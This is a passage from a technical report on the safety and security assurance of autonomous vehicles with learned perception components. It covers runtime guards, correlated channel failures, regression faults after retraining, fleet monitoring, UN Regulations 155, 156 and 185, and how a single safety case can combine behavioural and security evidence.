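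A fail-safe vehicle can deal with a failure by stopping, while a fail-operational one must keep driving safely. A motorway car has to be fail-operational at least until it reaches the hard shoulder. If that takes 15 seconds at 20 m/s, it travels 300 metres and may have to cross lanes of traffic. The fallback system then needs to detect lane markings and vehicles on all sides. It probably needs learned components for this, and will be almost as hard to verify as the system it replaces.

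A remote driver is not a workable fallback at these speeds. In Aniculaesei and colleagues' design, a person in a control centre examines the situation after a delivery van makes an emergency stop and decides how it should continue. That is reasonable because the van has already stopped. But if a remote driver needs 5 seconds to understand what is happening, a car at 30 m/s will travel 150 metres in that time.

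The containment premise is therefore much weaker for a motorway car than for the shuttle, even if their monitors are equally good, so the car's learned component has to be more reliable.

### An end-to-end driver

A guard can check an end-to-end driver that outputs only steering and throttle commands, with no object list, by predicting where those commands would take the vehicle. Musau and colleagues' guard works this way, and they tested it with a neural network that steers directly from camera images.

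The test vehicle was a one-tenth-scale racing car driving at up to 1.5 m/s. The guard used reachability analysis to calculate every position the car could reach if the current command continued for 1 second, allowing for uncertainty about the car's motion. If any of these positions touched a wall, an obstacle or the predicted path of another car, the guard switched to the safety controller. The calculation had to finish within 25 milliseconds because the car received a new command every 50 milliseconds.

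In simulation, the team tried three controllers at three speeds, with and without obstacles, and with two different numbers of opposing cars. Each setting had five one-minute runs. The published percentages correspond to these counts:

| Controller | Runs with a collision, without the guard | Runs with a collision, with the guard |
|---|---|---|
| Neural network steering from camera images | 41 of 60 | 12 of 60 |
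| Conventional code that follows a fixed path | 34 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Conventional code that steers towards the widest gap | 6 of 60 | 10 of 60 |

The guard eliminated all collisions for the path follower. With the guard, the neural network still collided in 12 runs, about 30% of the number without it. This is far worse than the guard in the first section's example, which fails in only 1 of 100 cases. Musau and colleagues write that collisions also decreased for the gap follower, but their table shows an increase. With the guard active, the gap follower had ten collisions, all at the lowest speed and in settings where it had none without the guard.

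The safety controller, a slower version of the same gap follower, was one likely weakness. The team had not verified it because their aim was to test the switching rule. In later experiments, they eliminated the remaining collisions by predicting further ahead, but the safety controller then had to take over much more often.

Uncertainty has a similar effect. When the guard had an exact model of the car and its position, the neural network was in control about 80% of the time. With 30% uncertainty about the car's parameters, this fell to 45% of the time. When the car also had to estimate its own position and the parameter uncertainty rose to 45%, the network was in control less than 2% of the time. A guard can therefore be conservative enough to be safe but leave the component almost no driving.

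Timing also affects how far engineers can trust a guard. On the model car's onboard computer, up to 1.6% of calculations missed their deadline, because an ordinary operating system does not guarantee when a program will run. A guard for a passenger vehicle would need a real-time system and a safe response, such as braking, to a late result.

The experiment shows that a runtime guard can work without access to the driving network's internals. But an end-to-end network doesn't output a list of obstacles, so the guard has to get that information from another source. Musau and colleagues assumed that the guard already had the position and speed of every other car.

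### When the guard shares the component's errors

On a real road, the guard needs its own perception. If the shuttle's guard calculated RSS distances from the detector's object list, it would calculate no distance to a pedestrian missing from that list. It would therefore fail every time the detector missed someone, even with a correct formula and verified code. In the first section's inequality, P(guard fails, given an unsafe output) would be 1 for these errors.

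A separate sensor helps only if it works where the component fails. The TIGARS golf cart's lidar monitor was supposed to cover the camera's blind spot, but in the laboratory it either missed obstacles there or measured their distance poorly. Bloomfield and colleagues moved the obstacle to where the lidar could detect it so that the tests could continue. Even then, the lidar log showed that the cart should have stopped much earlier than it did, and the team had not yet found the cause.

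These early tests are weak evidence of how well a finished lidar guard would perform, but they show that a guard can look independent on a diagram and still fail at the one task it was added to do. An assessor should test the guard in situations where the component is known to perform poorly, without moving the obstacle.

The cart also had two ways of measuring distance, lidar and a stereo camera. When two channels disagree, a majority vote can't settle it, so designers have to add a third channel or decide in advance which one to trust. The cart's designers gave priority to the lidar and used the stereo camera as a check. Bloomfield and colleagues note that assessing this arrangement requires a detailed analysis of how the two channels' failures correlate.

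### What correlation does to two channels

Engineers have long hoped that separately developed systems would fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), using 27 programs that students at two universities wrote from the same specification. Each program had to pass 200 randomly generated tests. The Shape of Code blog post *reliability via n version programming* (2026) explains that each program got a different set of tests because a common set might have filtered out the faults that the programs shared.

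Knight and Leveson then ran all the programs on a million inputs. The programs were individually very reliable, but two or more failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict, enough to reject independence at the 99% confidence level. Ganssle, who writes about embedded systems, notes that this conclusion comes with many caveats. The experiment covered one problem and used student programmers. Bloomfield and colleagues report that later experiments, including some for the nuclear industry, also found correlated failures. One explanation is that some inputs are harder than others, so independent developers make mistakes on the same ones.

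The effect on a two-channel system is easy to calculate. Suppose the detector and the guard each fail on 1 demand in 1,000, so p = 0.001, and harm follows only if both fail. If r is the correlation between their failures, then

P(both fail) = p² + r × p(1 − p).

| Correlation r | Both channels fail | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000,000 | the same |
| 0.01 | 1 in 91,000 | 11 times as often |
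| 0.1 | 1 in 9,900 | about 100 times as often |
| 0.5 | 1 in 2,000 | about 500 times as often |
| 1 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 times as often |

One uncommon condition that affects both channels can be enough to produce a correlation of 0.1. Suppose the sun is low during 1% of demands, and each channel fails in 1 of 10 such cases and never at other times. Each still fails on 1 demand in 1,000 overall. Even if the channels fail independently of each other when the sun is low, both will fail in 1 of 100 low-sun cases, or 1 demand in 10,000, which gives a correlation of about 0.1.

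According to Bloomfield and colleagues, experiments on conventional software found that adding a second, separately developed version reduced the failure probability by a factor of 10 to 100 on average. For channels that fail once in 1,000 demands, this corresponds to a correlation of about 0.01 to 0.1. A second version is therefore well worth adding, but multiplying the two failure rates would overstate the reduction as a factor of 1,000.

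Those programs did the same job with the same inputs, so the figures are only a rough guide for a camera detector and a lidar guard. Low sun affects a lidar less than a camera, and the guard doesn't need to recognise what an object is. But heavy rain can affect both sensors, and a power failure can switch both off.

Testing the two channels together is not a practical way to prove that they are independent. Butler and Finelli argue in a NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence for systems that must be extremely reliable. To show with 95% confidence that its two channels fail together on fewer than 1 demand in a million, the shuttle would have to complete 3 million demands without a joint failure. At 50 demands a day, that would take 164 years.

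The manufacturer needs less testing if it tests the guard only on demands where the detector failed. If it collects 300 such failures and the guard would have stopped the shuttle in all of them, the zero-failure formula gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100 on the guard's probability of failure on these demands. At one detector failure per 1,000 demands, a fleet of 100 shuttles with attendants on board would encounter 300 failures in about 60 days. The usual assumptions still apply, so 300 failures at the same corner in sunny weather would not be enough.

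This result can stop holding when the supplier retrains the detector, even if the guard is unchanged. Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a network that classifies internet traffic as normal or malicious. Its accuracy on 170,603 test cases rose from 97.7% to 99%, but nearly half of its remaining errors, 784 cases, were ones it had previously got right. They warn that something similar could happen in a vehicle. If the lidar misses a kind of obstacle that the old detector reliably recognised, and the new detector misses it too, both channels now fail on it. They had not studied this in a vehicle, but the shuttle's manufacturer can check for it by running the guard on the new detector's failures as well.

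### One intruder and both channels

Accidental faults seldom disable the detector and the guard at the same time, but an intruder can deliberately disable both. In the first section's example, accidental failures caused harm on 1 demand in 100,000. If an intruder controls both on one day in 10,000 and makes them fail on every demand that day, the attack causes harm on an average of 1 demand in 10,000, which is ten times the accidental rate.

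Whether one intruder can do this depends on what the channels share. If both run on the same computer, taking it over may be enough. If they run on separate computers but receive software from the same update server, signed with the same key, anyone who steals the key can replace the software on both. A dishonest mechanic with access to both units doesn't need the key if the debug ports are open. The engineers should therefore trace every attack path from the hazard analysis to see whether it reaches the guard as well as the detector.

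In Aniculaesei and colleagues' design, the control centre can switch the guard on or off, choose how the van drives, and select a mode with a smaller safety zone so that the van can pass through a narrow gap at low speed. An intruder in the control centre could therefore switch off the guard and leave the automated driving on. The team built the switching logic with a tool that supports verification, which helps to show that each request has the right effect, but not that it came from the operator.

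The safest guard for the shuttle has its own lidar, computer and power supply, is wired directly to the brakes, and has no outside connection. This is safer than only separating the vehicle's networks, because an intruder who gets through the gateway still can't reprogram the guard. Only someone with physical access could change its software, and the person who approves those changes should not be able to release new detector weights. The control centre could request a lower speed limit but could not switch the guard off.

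A guard like this also makes the shuttle less dependent on the integrity premise. Testers are unlikely to find a hidden trigger in the detector, but the lidar measures the distance to a pedestrian whatever the detector's weights contain. An attacker who hides someone with a printed pattern would also have to blind the lidar with a laser at the same moment. Attacks on both sensors are possible, and researchers have already misled a camera and a lidar with a single physical object, but such attacks are much harder to repeat across a city than one that needs only a poster.

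The guard can't contain every kind of harm an intruder might cause. It can apply the brakes when the detector fails to, but it can't release them when a compromised detector stops the shuttle in the middle of a junction. If the designers let it release the brakes, it could also cancel a justified stop.

Isolation also prevents the manufacturer from fixing a flaw in the guard over the air. A technician has to visit every shuttle, and until then the manufacturer must either keep the fleet in the depot or run it with a guard it knows is defective.

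## Approval rules, updates and monitoring in service

A shuttle that was safe when an authority approved it will soon run different software on streets that have changed. The continuity premise is that the other four premises stay true despite these changes. The most frequent test of this premise is the routine installation of a retrained detector.

### A better average can hide new faults

Bloomfield and colleagues saw the problem in their internet-traffic classifier. Retraining made it more accurate overall, but it misclassified 784 test sessions that the earlier version had classified correctly. They first trained it on 40% of about a million recorded sessions, then retrained it on those and another 40%. Retraining also corrected about 3,000 old errors, so total errors on the 170,603 test sessions, none of which were used to train either version, fell from about 3,900 to about 1,700.

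The team calls the new errors regression faults, after the regression tests programmers run to check that a repair has not broken something else. In hand-written code, a programmer can often limit that check to the functions that use the changed lines. Retraining can change every weight in a network, so any part of its behaviour may change.

The 784 sessions are less than half a percent of the test set, and they come from one network unrelated to driving. A pedestrian detector might do better or worse. However, the team also found regression faults in groups of networks that decide jointly, and knew of no theory guaranteeing that the gains from retraining outweigh these faults.

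When the shuttle's detector is updated, it matters which pedestrians the new errors affect. Suppose the old detector misses 1 pedestrian in 100,000 by day and 1 in 500 after dark, and 20% of demands happen after dark. The supplier retrains it on night-time images, and the new version misses 1 in 2,000 after dark but 1 in 10,000 by day. The overall miss rate falls from about 4 in 10,000 to about 2 in 10,000, but the shuttle is now ten times as likely to miss someone in daylight, including children crossing outside a school. If the manufacturer set the shuttle's speed limit past the school using the old daytime rate, that part of the safety case is now wrong.

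### What to retest after an update

The most informative test is to run both versions on the same recorded demands and look at each case where only the new one fails. Such a case counts against the update even if the total number of misses has fallen. The comparison also allows some of the old evidence to carry over, because

P(new version fails) ≤ P(old version fails) + P(new version fails where the old one succeeded).

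Suppose the manufacturer has already shown that the old version fails on fewer than 1 demand in 10,000. It then replays 30,000 recorded demands and finds none that only the new version misses. By the zero-failure formula, the rate of such demands is below 1 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. The new version therefore fails on fewer than 2 demands in 10,000, twice the old limit, and the combined confidence is only guaranteed to be 90%. With the same result on 300,000 recorded demands, the limit would be 1.1 in 10,000.

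Replaying 30,000 demands at five seconds of video each takes about 42 hours, whereas one shuttle would need 600 days to meet them on the road. The recordings must represent the route, and the supplier must not have trained on them. Replay works only for a component that does not affect what the camera sees next. An end-to-end driving system would have steered differently from the recorded vehicle, so engineers have to test it in a simulator or on a track.

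They can also install the new version in shadow mode, where it receives live images but cannot affect the brakes, while the old version drives. A fleet of 100 shuttles, each meeting 50 demands a day, would meet 30,000 in six days, on current streets and in current weather.

The other premises need fresh evidence too. An input check like SMIRK's learns from the same images as the detector, so if the detector is retrained on night scenes, the check must be too. The attack team has to try its printed patterns again, and the lidar guard needs testing against the new detector's failures. A change outside the vehicle can also make evidence out of date. If the city opens a lane for electric scooters along the route, the weights and their signature remain valid, but the old test scenes no longer represent the street.

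### Warning signs before a crash

In-service monitoring is meant to catch what these tests missed. Crashes and injuries are lagging indicators, which reveal a problem after it has hurt someone. Leading indicators, such as near misses, tend to come before harm and happen far more often.

Counting the guard's interventions shows much sooner than counting injuries that an update has made the detector worse. In the fleet of 100 shuttles, the detector fails on 1 demand in 1,000 and the guard fails in 1 of 100 such cases. The guard has to step in about five times a day, and someone is harmed about once every 20 days. If an update doubles the detector's failure rate, the guard steps in about 70 times in the first week instead of 35, which is very unlikely to be chance. A manufacturer that counted only injuries would see about six in two months instead of three, and could easily attribute the increase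 to chance.

Intervention counts omit occasions when both the detector and the guard miss a person. The manufacturer would learn of these from a crash, a complaint or an attendant's report. A drop in interventions can therefore mean that the detector has improved or that the guard has become worse.

General measures of risky driving are less specific. A European Commission paper of October 2026, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, an online archive of vehicle regulations, tested how well two of them separate crashes from normal driving. It used SHRP2, a collection of recorded human driving with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, and time to collision scored 0.832. The score is the chance that a measure ranks a random crash as riskier than a random stretch of normal driving, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

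With an AUC of 0.883, a threshold that catches 80% of crashes might also flag about 20% of normal drives. If one drive in 10,000 ends in a crash, that is about 2,500 normal drives flagged for each crash caught. Such a measure can show that a whole fleet is following other vehicles more closely than last month, but it is of little use for judging a single drive. It is also based on data from human drivers, whose crashes may have different warning signs from crashes caused by a network failing to detect a person.

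### Failure rates by driving condition

A fleet-wide average can hide a weakness in fog in the same way that average accuracy hid the regression faults. Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026), in *CUBICS*, propose keeping a separate record for each driving condition. They divide the operational design domain into situations, such as "rain at night", and assume that the component's failure rate is roughly constant within each. After r successes and s failures in a situation, the estimated chance of success is

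(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

This is the same as starting every situation with one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which matter less as real evidence accumulates. If the vehicle cannot identify its situation with certainty, it splits each result between the possible situations according to their probabilities. For example, if there is an 80% chance that it is raining, a missed pedestrian adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather.

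The method first recovered the failure rates that the team had built into a simulation with eight situations and 5,000 operating cycles. The team then trained a standard object detector, YOLOv12, on BDD100K, a collection of 100,000 road images labelled by weather and time of day, and counted how many of the labelled people in the validation images the detector found.

| Situation | People found | People missed | Estimated chance of finding a person |
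|---|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65% |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65% |
| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 58% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25% |

These figures count every labelled person in a single image and treat a distant, half-hidden person the same as someone in front of the bumper, so they are not failure rates per demand. Their value lies in the comparison between rows. The overall 65% looks precise because it is based on almost 25,000 people, but it does not indicate the result in fog.

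Only 22 people appear in fog at dawn or dusk. Herd and colleagues class this situation as one where performance seems adequate but needs more data. That is too generous, because a conventional 95% interval for 5 out of 22 runs from about 8% to 45%, well below 65%. The interval treats the 22 people as independent, but several may be in the same picture. Either way, the suggested response of keeping the vehicle out of fog or collecting more evidence there first is sensible.

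Wrong weather labels would distort the detection rate estimated for each condition. If the system mislabelled 22 clear-day records of people as fog records, 14 of them detections and 8 misses, the estimated detection rate in fog would rise from 25% to 43%. Conditions with few records are the easiest to distort in this way, and they tend to be the ones engineers most need to know about.

Defining situations more finely also requires more data. Ten conditions with two values each give 1,024 combinations. If the shuttle's 30,000 clean demands were spread evenly, each combination would have about 29, enough to show only that the detector fails on fewer than about 1 in 10 demands in that combination. Herd and colleagues suggest grouping situations into a hierarchy, so that evidence from similar situations can inform estimates for rare ones, but they have not built this.

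The method's most serious limitation for the continuity premise is that it never discounts old evidence. Suppose the record for rain holds 10,000 demands with 10 failures, and a new version then fails on 10 of its first 1,000 demands. The combined record gives a failure rate of about 1 in 550, but the new version's own rate is 1 in 100. The shuttle's manufacturer should therefore start a new record with every release, and carry old results over only through a case-by-case comparison. Herd and colleagues also acknowledge that the estimate does not cover unforeseen and adversarial conditions, because nobody has defined a situation for them.

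Their study used a fixed set of labelled images, but nobody labels the pedestrians that a vehicle in service misses. The shuttle could use its lidar to find possible missed pedestrians for a person to review, but this would again leave out anyone both sensors missed.

### What Regulations 155 and 156 require

Two UN regulations already require manufacturers to look after a vehicle once they have sold it. Regulation 155, in force since January 2021, covers cybersecurity. An approval authority first audits the manufacturer's cybersecurity management system, which means its procedures for finding and dealing with risks, testing the result and managing suppliers. If the system passes, the authority issues a certificate that lasts at most three years. The manufacturer must then show, for each vehicle type, that it has assessed the risks and put proportionate protections in place. It must also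 keep monitoring for attacks and new vulnerabilities, and report to the authority at least once a year.

Regulation 156 applies the same approach to software updates. The manufacturer needs an audited update management system that records the software versions relevant to an approval. Before releasing an update, the manufacturer has to assess whether the change affects any approved system and, if so, go back to the authority. It must also protect updates against tampering, usually by signing them. If an update fails halfway, the vehicle has to restore the earlier version or enter a safe state.

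Together these rules support much of the integrity premise, and the authority learns how attackers have changed from the annual report that Regulation 155 requires. The rules give less assurance about behaviour. Regulation 156 requires the shuttle's manufacturer to ask whether new weights affect emergency braking, but it does not specify how to find the pedestrians that only the new version misses. A supplier could follow every update procedure, deliver the file intact and still introduce regression faults.

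Regulation 155 is also better suited to some attacks than others. Its catalogue of threats is organised around areas such as back-end servers, communication channels, update procedures and external connections. An attacker who hangs a misleading poster by the road uses none of these. A thorough manufacturer would still include the poster in its risk assessment, but one that worked only through the catalogue could overlook it.

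### Two driving regulations

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, voted for two texts on automated driving itself. UN Regulation 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types and recognise one another's approvals under a 1958 agreement. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it covers cars, buses, goods vehicles and two categories of light vehicle. Global Technical Regulation 26 sets largely parallel requirements under a 1998 agreement, whose members include the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

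According to a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), the Japanese co-chair explained that both drafts rely more on the safety management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods with pass marks. This approach suits a black-box component because a developer could tune a network to any fixed test course. It also leaves much more to the judgement of the people who assess the safety case.

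Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026) reports that the January 2026 draft required the system to be free from unreasonable risk and to drive at least as well as a competent and careful human. This standard is hard to measure against because nobody records how many miles competent and careful drivers cover.

**Safety management.** UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the whole life of the automated driving system. For the shuttle, the auditor would want to see who decides whether a retrained detector is good enough, and what happens when the number of guard interventions rises. The audit examines an organisation's usual practices, so a manufacturer can pass it and still issue a bad release.

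**Safety case.** The manufacturer must document a safety case for the entire driving task, supported by virtual, track and road tests, according to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026). The same summary describes a European Commission proposal for accompanying guidance, which would judge the tests' coverage by operating environment, required behaviours, scenario types and traffic rules. The proposal acknowledges that none of these criteria can robustly document coverage on its own. The assessor can then run confirmatory tests inside the operational design domain, at its edge or beyond it.

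Test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. The golf cart's simulator would need extensive justification because the same test could give different results. A further Commission proposal for the guidance names ISO/IEC 17025, a standard for laboratory competence, as a useful reference but leaves accreditation optional.

After approval, the manufacturer has to monitor its vehicles and report specified occurrences. The draft guidance includes reporting templates and thresholds, but choosing what should trigger a report is difficult. Two industry associations objected that sudden deceleration is an unreliable sign of a crash in heavy vehicles. The shuttle's guard also brakes hard to avoid crashes, so counting every hard stop as a crash would swamp the reports with cases where the guard worked. Ignoring hard stops altogether would lose a good leading indicator.

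Under a proposal by the engineering society SAE, a manufacturer whose vehicle crashes during testing would have to carry out a root-cause analysis and, if the driving system contributed, provide evidence before approval that it had dealt with the causes. This is harder for black-box components. With an end-to-end network, engineers may be able to reproduce the error from recorded inputs and retrain the network to remove it without learning why it happened. The assessor would have to decide whether that counts as finding the root cause.

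The working group expects at least two rounds of amendments to the texts, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In a September 2026 paper, Britain listed requirements in Regulation 185 that have no matching assessment provision, and assessment provisions that match no requirement. The Commission has proposed adding an emergency recovery plan for failures that affect a whole fleet, according to another GlobalAutoRegs summary. Such a plan would matter most after a bad update or an attack on the update server, when 100 shuttles might need their old weights restored on the same morning.

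### When the rules take effect

After the June vote, the United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft of Regulation 185 on 30 July 2026 and gave them six months to object. Unless more than one-fifth of them do, the regulation will count as adopted and take effect at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, from Connected Automated Driving, put the expected entry into force about a month away, but the legal notification is the better authority. An individual country can still reject the regulation or postpone applying it.

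Global Technical Regulation 26 has no direct effect on manufacturers. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026) explains that each country in the 1998 agreement is expected to start a process for adopting some or all of the text into its own law. A country that finds it cannot do so explains why in writing.

China's representative described a national regulation based on the draft, with additional and more detailed provisions. In the United States, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety management, safety cases and monitoring. It planned to take comments until 31 July 2027. The June vote did not oblige American manufacturers to follow the new UN requirements, but they can treat them as an indication of what the US guidance may contain.

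### Systems that learn in service

The UN working party on automated vehicles, GRVA, has discussed for years how to treat components that learn in service. GlobalAutoRegs' *Views on Artificial Intelligence* (2022) reports that in 2022 the manufacturers' association OICA supported GRVA's view that a new version of AI software relevant to an approval also needs approval. GlobalAutoRegs also records that, at another session, France welcomed the principle of validating software and then freezing it, and an expert from the UN's telecommunications agency advised considering a general ban on online learning. OICA's expert named poisoned data as a major issue.

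These positions were taken in a debate and are not part of the 2026 regulations. They do suggest a workable division, in which vehicles collect data in service but change their behaviour only through a tested release. This division does not settle how large a change must be before an authority reviews the system again. In May 2026, the group that drafted the driving regulations still listed system updates and their thresholds as later work.

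The Netherlands proposed another approach in October 2026, an AI management system alongside the existing ones for safety, cybersecurity and updates. It would cover training data, model development, change control and monitoring, without requiring AI-specific product tests or re-approval of model updates. Manufacturers could then make urgent repairs without waiting, possibly for months, for an authority to approve each retrained detector. But a sound process might well have produced the update to Bloomfield's classifier, and only a case-by-case test would have revealed its 784 new errors. An audit can check that the manufacturer always runs such a test, and the proposal would be much stronger if it also required the manufacturer to keep every result for inspection.

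### Britain, California and access to the model

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to write safety principles intended to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The draft principles include neither cyber resilience nor explainability as a separate principle.

If cybersecurity is left to a specialised rule such as Regulation 155, the security and safety assessments may both miss some attacks. A security team may treat the misleading poster as a perception problem, while the safety team treats it as sabotage and leaves it out of the failure rate. Adding a separate, vaguer cybersecurity principle could duplicate paperwork, which is a reasonable argument for relying on the specialised rule alone. The principle also would not settle how to test for such a poster, but it would make somebody responsible for dealing with it.

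Explainability is harder to turn into a requirement. A manufacturer could satisfy a loosely worded principle with a few saliency maps. Investigators would benefit more from a duty to keep the sensor recordings, the outputs and the exact software version, because they could then replay the event through the same frozen weights.

California's 2026 rule also uses a safety case, but it can govern only which driverless vehicles operate on Californian roads, whereas Regulation 185 is designed so that countries recognise each other's approvals.

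None of the UN rules appears to require manufacturers to disclose a learned component's weights. NHTSA's list of the draft global regulation's contents covers the driving task, interaction with users, safety management, testing, the safety case and monitoring, but includes no duty to disclose the model's internals. Regulations 155 and 156 also rely on audits, documents and tests. An assessor who finds a safety case unconvincing can refuse approval. This gives the manufacturer a strong reason to disclose more, but it does not give the assessor a right to inspect the network.

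Japan raised the issue in an October 2026 proposal on end-to-end systems, citing limited visibility into their decisions and difficulty in reproducing their behaviour and finding the cause of an accident. It proposed identifying the main issues, discussing whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amending the texts. A separate UN reference document on AI in vehicles is due in June 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

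The more immediate question for the shuttle's manufacturer is what its supplier will disclose. Britain has set out initial ideas for approving a driving system as a separate unit, so that a supplier could undergo one assessment for several vehicle types. The paper lists withheld information and unclear legal responsibility among the difficulties. If a supplier could present an approval certificate instead of its test results, the manufacturer would be less likely to notice that the detector's evidence came from vehicles with sensors the shuttle lacks.

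## Joining behavioural and security evidence in one safety case

The shuttle's manufacturer now has test results from its engineers, an audit of the supplier, a report from the attack team and records of how the lidar guard performed. Different people produced these for different purposes, and the manufacturer has to draw one conclusion from them about the risk to pedestrians.

### How the premises combine

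A safety argument that relies on a test result also depends on security. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) give an example in which a software test is sound only if three claims hold: the testers can tell a right outcome from a wrong one, the procedure is sound, and the tested software is the actual software. The third claim is the integrity premise.

On a demand where an attacker has tampered with neither the detector nor its input, the assessor can use the detector's test results and the guard's record together to put an upper limit on the chance of harm. If an attacker has tampered with either, the assessor should assume that the detector's output is unsafe and rely on the guard alone.

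| Premise | Evidence | Barrier | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Tests on recordings from the route | Separate team holds the test images | Few wheelchair users in the recordings |
| Integrity | Tested file's hash matches the signed file's | Signatures, secure boot, provenance records | Hidden trigger planted before signing |
| Input | Six weeks of work by the attack team | Message authentication, image-quality check | A pattern the team did not find |
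| Containment | Guard's results on 300 detector failures | Guard has no outside connection | Someone with access to both units disables both |
| Continuity | Case-by-case comparison of each new version | Version counter, monitoring in service | A new attack method between reviews |

More ordinary driving would reduce the doubt about wheelchair users but would barely affect the others.

### One case or two linked cases

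The manufacturer can put the behavioural and security evidence into one safety case, or keep separate safety and security cases that share certain claims. With separate cases, the security team argues that every shuttle runs the tested weights, and the safety team relies on that claim without repeating the argument.

In *Disruptive Innovations and Disruptive Assurance*, Bloomfield, Khlaaf and colleagues (2019) want security to be part of the whole lifecycle. They recommend mapping the clauses of PAS 11281, the BSI code on security and safety, onto the claims of an assurance case. An assessor can then see in a single argument that confidence in the detector's miss rate depends on who holds the signing key.

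Troubitsyna, Alvarez and colleagues (2024), in *Methods and Tools for the Engineering and Assurance of Safe Autonomous Systems*, report on a seminar where researchers and engineers discussed what happens when safety and security are not integrated. Safety and security teams often work separately. The participants agreed that ISO 26262, ISO/SAE 21434 and UN Regulation 155 give no clear method for bringing security risks into a safety assessment, so companies have invented their own.

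Keeping the cases separate also has advantages. Security teams need to release patches often, while safety engineers prefer to change as little as possible, and an integrated case might need a full review after every patch. A document that lists every known weakness would also help an attacker, so fewer people should read it than need to read the safety case.

Troubitsyna and colleagues add that safety is compositional and security is not, because secure parts can form an insecure whole. For example, the shuttle's isolated guard and a technician's laptop may each pass a security review, but if the laptop connects to both the guard and the depot network, it gives an intruder a route between them. This overstates the contrast with safety, since correlated failures also prevent engineers from assuming that safe parts make a safe system. Still, the point about security means that someone has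 to examine the links between the two cases as well as the cases themselves.

A reasonable compromise is to have one main argument and keep the security details in a separate document. With the method in Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, a separately assessed case can be used as a single claim in the main argument, like a lemma in a proof.

The safety case needs the claim that every shuttle runs the weights named in the test report. A security team might conclude only that "the risk of unauthorised software is acceptable", which is weaker because the team can accept that risk and leave a known weakness open if an attack seems too laborious. Each shared claim should also have an owner and a list of events that cancel it, such as the theft of a signing key.

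Published examples are too incomplete to settle which arrangement works better. *Towards Understanding and Applying Security Assurance Cases for Automotive Systems* (2024) found very little use of security cases in the car industry, although safety cases have been common there for years. It describes a tool whose developers claimed it suits both safety and security, but their example covered only safety. In *I came, I saw, I certified*, Sivakumar, Belle and colleagues (2024) observe that researchers who propose methods for safety cases for systems with learned components often don't publish a complete case.

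The templates that Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) wrote for Dstl come closer to an integrated example. They cover a learned sensor, its monitor and later changes to the system, including a claim that changes are "deployed correctly". A manufacturer still has to supply the evidence and adapt the reasoning to its own vehicle.

### How many attacked demands the shuttle can tolerate

The following illustration uses invented numbers to combine accidental and deliberate harm. Let a be the share of demands that are under attack, q_n the chance of harm on a demand without an attack, q_a the chance of harm on a demand with one, and T the highest chance of harm that is tolerable overall. The average chance of harm must not exceed T:

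(1 − a)q_n + a·q_a ≤ T.

Solving for a gives

a ≤ (T − q_n) / (q_a − q_n).

Under the shuttle's earlier figures, 1 demand in 100,000 led to harm, which meant an injury about every 20 days in a fleet of 100. Suppose the manufacturer has since improved the detector and the guard, so that q_n is 1 in 10 million, and that T is 2 in 10 million. The fleet meets about 1.8 million demands a year, so T corresponds to one injury every 2.7 years.

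Suppose an attack always makes the detector miss the pedestrian, the guard fails in 1 of 10 such cases, and half of the people left unprotected get out of the way. Then q_a = 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, and a can be at most about 2 in a million, which is between three and four attacked demands a year for the whole fleet. A single shuttle meets about five demands an hour, so an attacker who controlled its detector would use up the fleet's yearly allowance in about 44 minutes.

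If the attack also defeats the guard, q_a rises to 0.5 and the limit falls tenfold, to 0.2 in a million. One compromised shuttle would then use up the year's allowance in under five minutes.

These limits are hard for the security barriers to meet. If nobody notices a compromised shuttle until the end of the day, it will have met 50 demands under attack. The limits allow that only about once in 14 years across the fleet, or once in 137 years if the attacker also controls the guard. The manufacturer therefore has to make such attacks rare, notice them within minutes and keep the guard out of the attacker's reach. Protecting the guard is the easiest of these to check before the shuttle enters service.

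The result also depends on how much of T is used up by accidental failures. If their rate, q_n, is really 1.9 in 10 million, the limit on attacked demands falls to 0.2 in a million even with a working guard. Driving alone could hardly rule out such a rate, because the zero-failure bound requires 30 million clean demands to support a rate of 1 in 10 million, and the fleet would take 16 years to encounter that many.

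Nobody can measure the attack rate, a, in advance, because attacks have no stable frequency. A year without attacks therefore proves little. If attacks did occur at a steady rate, 1.5 million demands without one would support an upper limit of 2 in a million, and the fleet would meet that many demands in 300 days.

A log of past attacks also omits the ones that nobody noticed. Bloomfield and Rushby retell a wartime example of the same problem. American officers deciding where to add armour to their aircraft had counted the bullet holes in the ones that came back. The fuselage had 1.73 holes per square foot and the engine 1.11. The statistician Abraham Wald advised armouring the places without holes, since aircraft hit there had not returned. The shuttle's log is similarly biased towards attacks that were easy to detect.

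The manufacturer can't estimate a, so it should use the formula to set a requirement. It can calculate how rare and how short attacks must be for the safety claim to hold, then judge whether the barriers can plausibly keep them that rare and short.

### One compromise can reach the whole fleet

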